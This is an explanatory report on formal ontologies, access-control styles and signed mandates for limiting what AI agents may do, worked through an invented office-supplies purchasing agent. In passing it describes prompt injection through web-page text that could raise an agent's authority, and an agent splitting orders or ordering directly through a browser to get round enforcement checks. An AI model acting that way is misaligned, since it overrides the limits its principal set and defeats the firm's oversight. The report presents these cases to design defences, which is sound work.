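# Formal ontologies for specifying what AI agents are authorised to do

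## What is an ontology of authority, and why would an AI agent need one?

An ontology of authority is a formal vocabulary for describing who may do what, on whose behalf and within what limits. In computing, an ontology defines the kinds of thing in a domain and how they can be related, in a notation that software can process. The domain here is the authority of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out with tools. A tool is any function or service that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox or a supplier's order form. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

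Computer access controls were mostly designed for people and for programs with fixed behaviour, and they suit AI agents badly. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the user typically states a goal and the agent chooses the specific operations as it works. Two ways of reaching the same goal can involve different data and have different effects on the outside world, and permission for one does not necessarily cover the other.

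This report uses one invented example throughout. A firm's purchasing manager authorises agent A to order office supplies from three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Agent A may place orders of up to €200 without her confirmation, to a total of €1,000 a month. Orders above €200 and up to €500 need her confirmation and have a separate limit of €2,000 a month. The system rejects any order above €500.

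### What an access list leaves out

The simplest control is an access list, a table of who may use which resource. Agent A would get one line: agent A, ordering tool, allow. That line is enough to turn away agent B, but it treats €40 of paper and a €4,000 laptop alike. A price ceiling would fix part of this. The quota is harder because it depends on what the agent has already spent that month. Five orders of €190 come to €950, and an identical sixth brings the total to €1,140. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) describes a very similar case, in which the authority covers orders of up to $2,000 each but no more than $50,000 in a week. A simple bearer token, a credential that opens a resource to whoever presents it, has no standard way to express that.

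Purpose is missing too. If agent A orders a chair from Birch for the manager's holiday home, the supplier and the price may both be acceptable even though the chair is not for the firm. Madhira describes an IT operations agent that orders from an outside vendor without involving the procurement department. The firm knows which agent placed the order, but the order has still bypassed its financial controls.

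It also matters whom the agent acts for. Many systems rely on OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user with a token instead of the user's password. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that using OAuth 2.0 for agents without modification leads to either overly broad static keys or impersonation, in which the agent replays the user's token. With impersonation, Alder's records would show the purchasing manager buying toner at three in the morning, with no sign that a program did it.

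Finally, somebody decided that the firm could accept the risk of an unsupervised agent wasting €1,000 a month. That may have been the manager or the finance director, but an access list doesn't record who made the decision.

Zhou and Zhang's terms help to distinguish these things. Authority is the whole range of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce, and a permission is one specific allowed operation. A grant passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is a user's or reviewer's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. So the manager's power to spend the firm's money is authority, the €200 clause is a grant, and her click on a €350 order is an approval. The ordering tool may well accept orders of €5,000, but agent A's technical ability to place them does not authorise it to do so. The mandate is the record that holds the grants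 together. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines it as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke.

### Triples, graphs and ontologies

Most of what the access list lacks is information about how things connect, and a graph is a natural way to store that. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, use the term "knowledge graph" for a store of facts about the world in graph form, where each node stands for an entity and each edge for a relation between two of them. The smallest unit is the triple, one fact written as subject, relation, object:

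- (agent A, holds, mandate M)
- (mandate M, issued by, purchasing manager)
- (mandate M, covers supplier, Alder)

A triple links only two things, so it has no place for the €200. Hogan and colleagues describe the same problem with air routes, where an edge labelled "flight" from Santiago to Arica cannot also record the airline. One remedy is to make the flight a node, linked to both cities and the airline. Each clause of the mandate can likewise become a node, linked to its ceiling and its quota.

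An ontology adds definitions to this stored diagram, so that a computer can check it and draw inferences from it. Hogan and colleagues describe an ontology as a formal representation of what terms mean within the scope of their use, and they stress that this meaning is a convention. One ontology may define an event as having exactly one venue, which rules out the Olympics, while another may allow several. The firm likewise has to define "order". It must decide whether a €190 basket with €15 delivery counts as €190 or €205, and whether two baskets sent to Alder in the same minute are one order or two. Until it does, the €200 limit has no definite meaning, and an agent buying €380 of paper could comply with its wording by splitting the purchase in two.

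The second gain is consistency checking, which can catch only contradictions that follow from what the modellers wrote down. Suppose the ontology states that a mandate has at most one issuer, and a clerk enters both the purchasing manager and the finance director as issuers of mandate M. OWL, the Web Ontology Language and the most widely adopted of these languages, does not assume that different names refer to different things. A reasoner (the software that derives consequences from a graph and its ontology) will therefore conclude that the manager and the director are the same person. It will find a contradiction only if someone has also stated that they are different people.

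Inference means deriving facts that nobody entered. If the ontology states that whoever holds a mandate acts for its issuer, the first two triples above yield the new triple (agent A, acts for, purchasing manager). If it states that every order is a spending commitment, the finance department's existing rules on spending commitments apply to agent A's orders without anyone rewriting them. But a reasoner cannot determine whether €200 was a sensible ceiling. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly says that ontologies can make goals and constraints explicit and verifiable, but cannot determine which values a system should adopt.

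### The same rule in three styles

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and gives each user or agent a role. To express the manager's rule, the firm would make agent A an office-supplies buyer and allow office-supplies buyers to order from Alder, Birch and Cedar. Roles can express the amounts only if the firm creates a separate role for each price band, and even then they cannot express the quotas. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) describes a similar limit at Ericsson, with agents that manage mobile networks. A single role for every agent that feeds network data into the shared knowledge base gave each of them too much access. Splitting the role did not help because nobody could foresee all the sub-roles needed.

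Attribute-based access control tests properties instead of roles. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2014) describes a system that evaluates attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. The whole unattended clause can now be written as one rule: permit if the agent is A, the action is "order", the supplier is Alder, Birch or Cedar, the amount is at most €200, and this month's unattended total plus the amount is at most €1,000. A second rule covers the €200 to €500 band, with its own total and the extra condition that the manager has confirmed. Some component has to keep those totals and supply them accurately, because wrong attributes can lead to wrong decisions.

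Relationship-based access control derives permission from the links between things. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) writes each link as a tuple $(o, \ell, x)$, where $o$ is an object, $\ell$ is a relation label, and $x$ is the user or object that stands in that relation to $o$. Set membership then decides a request, since $\mathrm{Check}(u, \ell, o)$ holds exactly when $u$ belongs to $\mathrm{Users}(o, \ell)$. For the office supplies, the tuples would be (Alder account, covered by, mandate M) and (mandate M, holder, agent A), with matching entries for Birch and Cedar. A rule would let the holder of a mandate order from any account it covers. Deleting the "holder" tuple would cut agent A off from all three suppliers. The €200 condition goes on the "holder" link. OpenFGA, the open-source engine that Ibrahim and Li build on, treats a conditional link as present only when its condition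 holds for the request.

The styles overlap considerably. Ibrahim and Li note that relationships can encode roles as groups and many attribute conditions as guards on links, and the Ericsson design grants an agent access only when role, attribute and relationship tests all pass. The two papers disagree about inheritance. Ibrahim and Li want an employee's assistant to be able to inherit her document access, narrowed by an explicit scope, so that the firm doesn't have to write its rules twice. Abdelrazek and colleagues rule inheritance out because two agents with the same role may need quite different parts of the data. The narrowing matters for agent A because plain inheritance would give it all of the manager's spending power.

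### "Not forbidden" and "permitted"

These rules all use the word "may", and deontic logic, the branch of philosophical logic that deals with obligation and permission, gives a precise account of it. In the standard system, which goes back to G. H. von Wright in 1951, $O p$ means that $p$ is obligatory, and the other notions are defined from it. An action $p$ is forbidden when its absence is obligatory, $F p = O\neg p$, and permitted when it is not forbidden, $P p = \neg O\neg p$. The manager's mandate has all three. Agent A is permitted to order €60 of envelopes from Cedar and forbidden to place an order for €700. It is obliged to obtain confirmation before placing an order for €350, which logicians write as $O(c/b)$, meaning that $c$ is obligatory given $b$.

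Suppose that Birch offers agent A a credit account with thirty days to pay. No clause of the mandate mentions credit. Opening the account is permitted under the definition above, because nothing forbids it. The manager would be surprised, since by "permitted" she meant that she had said yes. Philosophers call the definition's sense weak permission and the manager's sense strong permission. A firm can use either, but it has to know which one it is using.

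I think the case for strong permission is better when the actor is an AI agent, because agents can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. Ibrahim and Li give the same reason for rejecting fixed OAuth scopes.

A list of prohibitions will omit some actions that should be forbidden, and an agent can take them. A list of permissions will have omissions too, but the agent is refused any action that isn't listed. Harmless steps, such as asking Cedar whether a chair is in stock, therefore also fail until someone grants them. Zhou and Zhang likewise say that an initial grant has to leave room for useful discovery while limiting the actions that can follow.

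When the manager allows orders from Alder, Birch or Cedar, she means that each of the three is permitted. In standard deontic logic, a permission for "a or b or c" guarantees only that at least one of them is permitted, so whoever encodes the mandate should write three separate permissions.

### One missing fact

Suppose the clerk who enters the mandate forgets the triple (mandate M, covers supplier, Cedar), and agent A then tries to buy the envelopes. Under closed-world reasoning, software treats an unrecorded fact as false, so Cedar is not covered. Under open-world reasoning, which OWL uses, an unrecorded fact is unknown, so the reasoner can't conclude whether Cedar is covered. Hogan and colleagues give the example of two Chilean cities with no flight between them in the graph. Closed-world reasoning concludes that there is no flight, while open-world reasoning leaves the question undecided.

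Whether the envelope order goes through depends on how the firm words its rule. If the rule is "permit only if the supplier is provably covered", both closed-world and open-world software refuse the order, because neither can prove that the supplier is covered. If the rule is "refuse if the supplier is provably not covered, otherwise permit", closed-world software refuses the order but open-world software permits it.

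Treating missing facts as false prevents unauthorised actions when the missing fact would grant authority, but can permit them when it would withdraw authority. If the missing triple instead recorded that the finance department had suspended Cedar, closed-world software would treat Cedar as in good standing and place the order. Abdelrazek and colleagues adopt denial by default as a principle, which covers missing grants but not missing suspensions.

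### Deciding and enforcing

A rule needs something to enforce it, so access-control systems distinguish the decision point, which works out whether a request is allowed, from the enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. When agent A submits a €180 order to Alder, the enforcement point holds the order and sends the details to the decision point, which looks up the mandate and the month's total and returns an answer. The enforcement point then releases or drops the order.

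XACML, an access-control language that the standards body OASIS first ratified in 2003, has four possible answers to whether an action is allowed: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. For Birch's credit account, the answer would be "not applicable" if no rule dealt with credit. The firm would then choose between weak and strong permission by setting what the enforcement point does with that answer.

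Separating the decision point from the enforcement point lets one set of rules serve many enforcement points, and it means the language model doesn't make the decision. But even if the decision point is flawless, agent A can bypass the enforcement point if it has a web browser and the manager's password for Alder's site, because it can order there directly. This would violate complete mediation, the security principle that every protected operation must be checked. Zhou and Zhang observe that complete mediation is hard with agents, since a single action may set off effects across tools, other agents and outside services. Abdelrazek and colleagues let one reasoner both decide and enforce. That suits a setting in which agents reach the knowledge base only through the reasoner, though the paper doesn't measure how well the design performs.

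### Partial models

No agreed ontology appears to cover principals, agents, mandates, capabilities, tools, harms and accepted risks together. The Ericsson design borrows its authorisation vocabulary from TM Forum, a telecoms industry body. That vocabulary has 26 concepts and 30 relations, including roles, permissions and target resources, yet Abdelrazek and colleagues still call for a unified authorisation ontology across telecoms standards bodies. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that existing business ontologies, such as the finance industry's, were built for data integration, not to constrain agents. The closest industry effort it names, the Agentic Ontology of Work, has eight entity types (agents, skills, intents, contexts, policies, memory, confidence and outcomes) but none for principals, harms or accepted risks.

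Another gap, according to *AI Identity*, is that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every server along the way trace the authority back to a human. An account of agent authority therefore has to take permissions from access control, duties from rights languages such as ODRL (a web standard for stating what people may and must do with digital content), and harms and accepted risks from risk management.

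## Which entities and links does such a model need?

Each class, or kind of thing, in an ontology adds work, because somebody has to keep its entries current. Ontology engineers therefore usually start from the questions that people will use the model to answer, and add a class when a question needs it. For agent A, these are the questions that an auditor or finance director might ask about an order of toner.

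### The parties around the agent

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, by João Dias Ferreira, distinguishes an agent's owner, which keeps it running and can suspend it or shut it down, from its principal, the person, organisation or authorised role it acts for. Ferreira's example is a vendor that operates an agent under a customer's mandate. The two roles can also be separate within a single firm. Suppose the firm's IT department runs agent A, which buys supplies for the purchasing manager, and one night the agent starts ordering toner every ten minutes. The IT department can switch it off, although it has no say over what the firm buys. The purchasing manager can revoke the mandate, which ends agent A's authority to act for her but leaves the program running.

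Allowing a role to be the principal helps when people change jobs. If the graph names a manager personally and she resigns, nobody in the organisation is responsible for the mandate she issued. Naming her post instead lets her successor revoke it.

The order may also come from someone else. When an office assistant types "we need toner", the assistant is the delegator, Ferreira's word for whoever assigns the agent a task, and the manager is still the principal. The model needs a link to the delegator so that people can later find out who asked for the toner. If the assistant asks for a €600 desk, agent A has to refuse, because on Ferreira's account an instruction operates within the mandate and cannot widen it. The same applies to the manager's own instructions, unless she issues one as an amendment to the mandate.

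Ferreira also uses the term "user" for a principal who is an individual person. This is narrower than everyday usage, which would call the assistant at the keyboard the user. The model doesn't need the term, since "principal" and "delegator" already cover both people.

Owner, principal and delegator work better as links than as classes. A sole trader who runs her own purchasing agent is all three. If the ontology declared owners and principals to be disjoint classes, a reasoner would find a contradiction when she was listed as both. The ontology can avoid this by using one class for parties and differently named links from parties to agents and orders.

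Security engineers use "principal" in another sense. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any participant that receives authorisations and to which their use can be attributed, so a coding assistant, the person who approves its requests and an AI reviewer are all principals. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud service likewise counts any person or service that it can authenticate and authorise. Agent A is a principal in this sense, while in Ferreira's sense the manager is agent A's principal. The graph needs separate names for the two meanings, because the difference causes trouble when a firm combines data from several systems.

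### What makes a record a mandate

The firm needs a record of the decision to let agent A spend money, so that it can check who made the decision and whether it still stands. Ferreira requires that the principal authorises the agent, that she can revoke the authorisation, and that the agent's behaviour on her behalf originates from the record. The kind of parameter the record stores doesn't matter.

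Ferreira applies this to a thermostat. Someone gives the device a task by setting the dial to, say, 20°C, and can change or clear the setting at will, so the setting counts as a minimal, partial mandate. The thermostat still isn't an agent, because Ferreira requires an agent to have standing intentions, perceive its situation, appraise what matters in it, select behaviour within constraints and revise its behaviour after feedback. A thermostat with a setting is a "delegated system". A rule that every holder of a mandate is an agent would therefore misclassify it.

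The thermostat also shows how little the definition requires. If a colleague in a shared office turns the dial from 20°C to 23°C, that could be a new mandate from a new principal or interference with the old one. Nobody can tell which from the dial, because it stores the temperature but not who set it. This hardly matters for heating, but it does for €1,000 of monthly spending, so the ontology should go beyond Ferreira's minimum and require every mandate to have a recorded issuer and date.

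Distinguishing a mandate from an ordinary setting is harder. According to Ferreira, a configuration that only tunes a service the system provides is not a mandate, but the same setting can become one if the principal records it as an act of delegation. If the manager marks Alder as a preferred supplier in the firm's purchasing software, Alder moves up the search results, but nobody has asked for a purchase. If she enters the same preference while charging agent A with restocking the stationery cupboard, the preference is part of a mandate. The stored value is the same in both cases, so software can't tell them apart by inspecting it. The manager has to declare which she means. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence on whether different people would sort the same settings in the same way.

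### Capability, role and authority

The graph has to record an agent's capability, meaning what it could do if every check failed, separately from what its mandate allows. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) writes $K_g$ for the actions that an agent $g$ is technically capable of, given its model, tools, credentials and environment, $R_g$ for the role somebody has assigned to it, and $A_{d,u,g}$ for the ceiling on its authority that principal $u$ declares in domain $d$. Neither $K_g$ nor $R_g$ can establish or raise that ceiling.

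Suppose, in the office supplies example, that Alder rebuilds its website and the limit on its order form rises from €5,000 to €20,000. Agent A can now place larger orders, but nobody at the firm has decided to allow them. If being able to place an order meant being authorised to place it, a supplier could raise its customers' spending limits by changing its order form.

Agent A's role is "office-supplies buyer", a phrase in the instructions that the IT department wrote for it. If someone changed the phrase to "head of procurement", a post whose human holder may sign for €50,000, agent A might propose larger orders, but its limit would remain €500. Shajari argues that role prompts steer behaviour without setting an enforceable boundary. They are also easy to tamper with. *AI Identity* warns that an attacker can manipulate an agent's instructions through prompt injection, in which the agent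 treats text it reads while working as a command. If a role conferred authority, an attacker could raise agent A's spending limit by putting such text on a web page that the agent reads.

More capability can still lead to more orders. If a software update lets agent A operate Cedar's website for the first time, it can start buying from Cedar, which the mandate already allowed. Shajari also treats temporary obstacles separately, as operational feasibility. When Birch's website is down, agent A can't order from Birch, but it has lost no authority. Shajari tested the wider system only on simulated trading, and the case for separating these terms rests on argument rather than on those tests.

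*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* seems to contradict this because it uses an agent's department to look up the most the agent may be allowed to do, but the limit itself comes from the organisation's access policy. Under such a policy, an engineering agent may receive a credential for reading databases and a legal agent may not. Shajari accepts such roles, provided that the governance system authenticates and enforces them. An official role therefore needs a link to a policy that somebody with authority has adopted, which a job title in a prompt lacks.

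"Capability" has a second meaning. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a capability is a token that gives its holder stated rights over a resource. It has an issuer, constraints and sometimes an expiry date or a limit on uses. A token that let agent A place ten orders with Birch would be an example. In a model of mandates, such a token is closer to a grant, and a firm that imported these tokens as capabilities would confuse what agent A is able to do with what it is authorised to do.

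### Tools, actions, resources and harms

Tools need a class of their own so that the firm can see which agents use a tool before disconnecting it, for example if the ordering tool starts sending every order twice. An action is one use of a tool. Oso, which sells authorisation software, centres authorisation and auditing on actions in its documentation, because a tool only defines what an agent is able to do. The graph needs a class of actions to show what agent A did in March as well as what it was allowed to do.

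Shajari writes an action request as

$$q = \langle g, a, r, x, \eta \rangle$$

where $g$ is the actor, $a$ the type of action, $r$ the resource, $x$ the parameters and $\eta$ the environment in which it would run. Agent A's request might be: agent A, place order, the firm's account with Alder, two toner cartridges for €180, the live purchasing system. The environment matters because the same request in a test system would spend nothing. The resource is the thing that the action uses or changes. If Alder reports that intruders have entered its customer accounts, the firm will want to know which orders went through its own.

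A tool has no authority of its own in Ferreira's scheme. It appears in the delegation graph, but it receives only a typed operation to carry out, so the ordering tool is never the "holder" of a mandate.

The last two entities the model needs are harms and risk acceptances. A harm is a bad outcome for somebody, such as money spent on toner that fits none of the printers. Including harms as nodes lets the firm check what could go wrong if it permits an action. A risk acceptance is a named party's recorded decision to go ahead despite a stated risk that remains after controls. In this example, it is the only record of who decided that the risk of wasting money on toner was acceptable.

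### The example as a graph

In the table, grant G1 is the clause that permits unattended orders of up to €200, and order 17 is for €180 of toner. Acceptance R is the finance director's decision to tolerate some wasted spending. The full graph would also contain the three suppliers, the grant for confirmed orders, the amounts and the quotas.

| Subject | Relation | Object | What the triple records |
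|---|---|---|---|
| agent A | owned by | IT department | owner |
| agent A | holds | mandate M | mandate |
| mandate M | issued by | purchasing manager | principal |
| mandate M | contains | grant G1 | clause of the mandate |
| grant G1 | permits | place order | permission |
| agent A | can use | ordering tool | capability |
| ordering tool | offers | place order | type of action |
| ordering tool | offers | open credit account | type of action |
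| order 17 | placed by | agent A | action and actor |
| order 17 | requested by | office assistant | delegator |
| order 17 | authorised by | grant G1 | basis for the action |
| order 17 | acts on | Alder account | resource |
| grant G1 | carries risk of | wasted spending | harm |
| acceptance R | covers | wasted spending | risk acceptance |
| acceptance R | made by | finance director | who accepted the risk |

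The links show that agent A bought the toner on the purchasing manager's authority. Order 17 has an "authorised by" link to grant G1, which is contained in mandate M, and mandate M has an "issued by" link to the purchasing manager. The office assistant is also linked to the order, but only as the person who asked for it.

Agent A is able to open a credit account, because it can use the ordering tool and the tool offers that action. But the only "permits" link in the table ends at "place order", so the agent is not authorised to open an account if the firm treats any action it has not permitted as refused.

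If the toner turns out to be the wrong type, the links show who accepted that risk. Order 17 links to grant G1, which carries the risk of wasted spending, and acceptance R records that the finance director accepted it. A different person authorised the purchase, which a single "approved by" field would have hidden.

### Is the agent a model, a running instance or a deployment?

"Agent A" is a single node in the table, but the name could refer to several things. *AI Identity* distinguishes the trained model, the configured deployment with its instructions and tools, and the running process. It notes that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once.

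A model is the most stable of these, since it stays the same until someone retrains it. But it is far too broad to hold a mandate. If the model held agent A's mandate, the firm's travel-booking assistant would also have the right to buy chairs if it ran on the same model. The model should still have its own node, because a flaw in it affects every agent that runs on it.

One mandate should cover all running instances of an agent, because an instance may exist for only a few seconds and the manager can't authorise each one. Separate mandates would also make quotas ineffective. If ten copies of agent A each held a mandate with a €1,000 monthly quota, together they could spend €10,000 a month without breaking a rule. A single mandate with one running total prevents this however many copies there are. Instances still need to be identifiable so that investigators can tell which process sent a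 bad order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes schemes that give each instance a globally unique identifier for that purpose.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. Whether the copies and the original are one agent or eighteen depends on what the count is for. The paper uses "thin identity" for tying an AI system's action to a human principal, and "thick identity" for telling AI agents apart as persistent units with coherent goals. Mandate M needs only thin identity, since the manager and her quota are the same whichever copy places the order. Arbel and colleagues want thick identity for a much more demanding use, which is to let the law penalise AI agents themselves.

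The remaining entity is the deployment, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) identifies by its model and version, its harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools), its tool catalogue, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, and the time when this configuration was in force. It argues that risk arises at this level, because a product with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials.

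A graph with a single node for OpenAI's coding agent Codex could not represent how much its modes differ in what they allow without a reviewer. Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes that involve authority, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and examined Codex in several modes. The approval modes could bring about 597 of the outcomes and the full-access mode all 599. Without a reviewer, however, Codex could achieve only 53% of the outcomes in the approval modes, compared with all of them in full-access mode.

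The drawback of tying a mandate to an exact configuration is that deployments change all the time. Each security patch would leave agent A without authority until the manager renewed its mandate, and the manager would soon be renewing mandates without reading them. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It defines the agent by its persistent parts, which are its identity record, its memory and its versioned code, prompts and tools, and treats the model, harness and host machine as replaceable. Under that definition, agent A keeps its mandate when its model is replaced, even if the new model is much worse at reading prices.

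Shajari's intermediate position is the most workable. The agent keeps its identity through a change, but nobody may presume that it keeps its authority. A test of the old version may still be genuine but no longer apply to the new one, and the system then reassesses how much of the declared authority is still justified. In the graph, agent A can be a lasting node that holds the mandate and links to dated configurations, which in turn link to running processes. Test results belong to a configuration, and each order should also identify the process that sent it. The firm still has to decide how much of agent A it can replace before the manager must issue a new mandate.

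### Is a tool an object or a bundle of possible actions?

The simplest model treats the ordering tool as one object that agent A either may or may not use. This matches how firms list and buy software, provides an obvious place to record facts about the tool, such as its supplier and version, and takes little upkeep. But permission to use the tool then covers everything the tool does. If it can open credit accounts and change the delivery address as well as place orders, agent A may do all of these.

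Treating the tool as a bundle of actions lets the manager permit only "place order", as in the table. Someone has to list the actions and revise the list whenever the supplier adds a feature. A complete list is impossible for a web browser or a command line.

Even a careful list can mislead if it covers one tool at a time. Chen and colleagues found that the planning mode of OpenCode, another coding agent, restricts the main agent's use of the ordinary file-editing function. In that mode, the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in standard mode, because it had other ways to change files. They therefore measure authority by outcomes rather than tools, although their list of outcomes is also finite and somebody had to choose what to include.

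The bundle is worth maintaining for the ordering tool, because the tool has few actions and the manager cares about the difference between buying toner and opening a line of credit. The tool can keep its own node for inventory and repairs, while the grants point to its actions. For a browser, it is safer to set the limit at the resource, because permission to use a browser amounts to permission for whatever it can reach. Alder could give agent A its own login and reject any order above €500 from that login, whichever tool the agent used.

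## What does a mandate contain, and how is an action checked against it?

In the graph, mandate M is a single node with a few links. To check an order against it, software needs the full record in a fixed format. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes such a format and a program to enforce it. The program is a proxy between an agent and its tools that forwards only the calls a mandate allows. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for finding and calling tools. Racioppi took the name *Mandato* from the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, under which one party acts in the name and on behalf of another, so that lawyers and auditors would recognise the terms.

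### The eight fields

Racioppi writes a mandate as a tuple, an ordered list of fields:

$$M = (id, P, A, \Sigma, \Gamma, V, D, \sigma_P)$$

The identifier $id$ is globally unique, so a log entry or a revocation can refer to exactly one mandate. The principal $P$ is a person, an organisation or an organisational role. The principal field ties $P$ to an identity that others can verify, for example through an electronic certificate or a company's digital seal. In agent A's mandate, the principal would be the post of purchasing manager.

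The field $A$ identifies the agent by a cryptographic key pair, a fingerprint of its deployment, and its model and version. On a strict reading, this ties the mandate to one exact configuration, so the manager has to sign a new mandate after every model update, even a harmless one.

The scope $\Sigma$ is a finite set of grants. The conditions $\Gamma$ concern the circumstances of a call rather than its content. For example, they could restrict agent A to office hours. They can also include a declared purpose, such as "restocking office supplies", which the proxy copies into every log record. The proxy cannot check whether an order serves that purpose, but the record would help an auditor investigating the order later.

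The validity window $V$ gives the mandate's start and end dates. The delegation policy $D$ states whether the agent may pass part of its authority to other agents. The manager would not allow agent A to do this.

The last field, $\sigma_P$, is the principal's digital signature over all the others. A signature covers an exact sequence of characters, so the system first writes the fields in one standard form. If someone changes €200 to €2,000 after the manager has signed, the signature no longer matches and the proxy refuses every call under that mandate. The signature also makes it hard for the manager to deny that she issued the mandate.

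### The parts of a grant

Each grant has four parts:

$$g = (\tau, \Pi, \kappa, q)$$

The first, $\tau$, names a tool. A grant can also name a family of tools, but the proxy works out which tools belong to the family when it first binds the mandate to a server, not at each call. Suppose a grant covered every tool whose name began with "order", and Birch later added one called "order on credit". If the proxy matched names at each call, agent A could start buying on credit without the manager's approval.

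The parameter limits $\Pi$ are tests on the details of a call. Racioppi allows five kinds of test: that a value equals a given value, belongs to a list, lies within a numeric range, begins with a given prefix (for checked identifiers only), or is present or absent. The manager needs a list for the suppliers and a range for the amount.

The oversight class $\kappa$ determines what happens to a call that meets the limits. Under "auto" it goes ahead, under "confirm" it waits for a person to confirm it, and under "forbid" the proxy refuses it and logs the attempt.

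The optional quota $q$ limits a rate or a total. Racioppi's example is a total payment per validity window. If the manager's mandate ran for a year, a total of €12,000 would let agent A spend all of it in January. She would need a quota that resets each month, or a new mandate each month.

Her whole arrangement takes two grants:

| Grant | Tool | Supplier | Amount | Oversight class | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
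| G1 | place order | Alder, Birch or Cedar | up to €200 | auto | €1,000 a month |
| G2 | place order | Alder, Birch or Cedar | above €200, up to €500 | confirm | €2,000 a month |

Orders above €500 need no grant, because the proxy refuses whatever no grant covers.

### Permit, escalate or deny

Racioppi defines the decision $\delta$ for a call $c$ under a chain of mandates $\mathcal{M}$, which for agent A contains only mandate M:

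$$\delta(c,\mathcal{M}) = \begin{cases} \text{PERMIT} & \text{if an admissible grant has } \kappa = \text{auto} \\ \text{ESCALATE} & \text{if an admissible grant has } \kappa = \text{confirm} \\ \text{DENY} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A grant is admissible for a call if the signatures are valid, the call falls within the validity window and meets the conditions, the tool matches, every parameter limit holds, and the quota is not exhausted.

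Suppose agent A sends four orders to Alder under a valid mandate. In the first three cases, it has spent nothing so far that month.

- **€150.** The order meets the limits of G1, whose class is "auto". The proxy permits it.
- **€320.** The amount is too high for G1 but within the range of G2, whose class is "confirm". The proxy escalates the order. It holds the call and shows the manager the order next to the clause that requires her confirmation.
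- **€620.** The amount is outside both ranges, so the proxy denies the order.
- **€150, with €900 of G1's quota already spent.** The supplier and amount satisfy G1, but the order would bring the month's total to €1,050. The amount is too low for G2, so the proxy denies the order.

The last result depends on including the new order when checking that the quota is "not exhausted". If $s$ is the amount already spent, $a$ the new order and $L$ the quota, the test is $s + a \le L$. Checking only whether some quota remains would let the order through, because €100 is left before it.

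The result also depends on G2's lower limit. If the manager had written "up to €500" instead of "above €200, up to €500", the last order would have met the limits of G2, and the proxy would have asked her to confirm it. She might prefer that to a refusal when the office runs out of paper late in the month.

Overlapping grants cause a more serious problem with "forbid". Suppose the manager tries to suspend Cedar by adding a grant that forbids orders from it, but leaves Cedar in G1. A €150 order from Cedar now matches both grants. The rule permits the order because an admissible "auto" grant exists, although Racioppi describes "forbid" as an outright refusal. To suspend Cedar under the rule as written, the manager has to remove it from G1 and G2.

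Under the last line of the rule, the proxy denies large orders. It also denies a call if there is no mandate, if the mandate has expired, if it cannot verify a signature or if it does not recognise the tool. The rule therefore implements strong permission.

### Why the tests are simple and no language model applies them

Racioppi deliberately keeps the language for parameter limits smaller than a programming language. A program can run forever, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. The five kinds of test always finish, and the time they take does not grow with the complexity of the rule. The proxy can also explain its decision in one line per test, which the finance director could check without a programmer. For the €620 order, the explanation under G2 would be "supplier is Alder, Birch or Cedar: true" and "amount is above €200 and at most €500: false".

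Some sensible rules can't be expressed this way, because each test checks only one value in the call. If Alder's tool took a quantity and a unit price but no total, the manager could not express her €200 limit, because the proxy would have to multiply the two. She also could not require agent A to choose the cheapest of the three suppliers, since that means comparing prices that are not in the call.

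Even when the call includes a total, someone has to check that it is right. If agent A fills in the amount itself, it could enter €180 for a basket that costs €260. Alder's system would have to reject any order whose price differed from the stated amount.

Agent A's language model chooses what to order, and ordinary software, without a language model, decides whether the mandate allows it. The same call under the same mandate and running total therefore always gets the same result. Prompt injection could sway a language model that judged the orders, but it does not affect a comparison between 620 and 500.

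An attacker who took control of agent A could still do anything its grants allow, including wasting up to €1,000 a month at the three suppliers without the manager's confirmation. Racioppi accepts this limitation because the tests restrict the agent's authority but cannot ensure that it uses good judgement. For example, an order for €190 of toner that fits none of the printers passes every test.

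The proxy can check only the calls that reach it. In Racioppi's design, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot contact them directly. That works for servers that the firm controls or that cooperate with it, but not for a supplier's public website.

### Revocation and ratification

The manager or a supervising role can revoke a mandate by signing another record that gives the mandate's identifier. The system sends the revocation to every enforcement point and adds it to the log.

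A proxy that has lost its connection will not receive the revocation, so the firm sets a maximum age for the proxy's list of revoked mandates. When the list is older than that, the proxy refuses all calls. Suppose the maximum is ten minutes, the connection fails just before 14:00, and the manager revokes the mandate at 14:00. The proxy could permit orders for almost ten more minutes. A maximum of one minute would shorten this period, but any network failure longer than a minute would halt purchasing.

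Ratification is approval after the event. Suppose agent A tries to order a €620 chair on Monday and the proxy denies the call. On Tuesday the manager decides the firm needs the chair and signs a record approving Monday's call. The original entry still shows a denial, and the new entry refers to it. Racioppi intends ratification to change the legal standing of an action without changing its history. Someone still has to order the chair, because the denied call never reached Alder.

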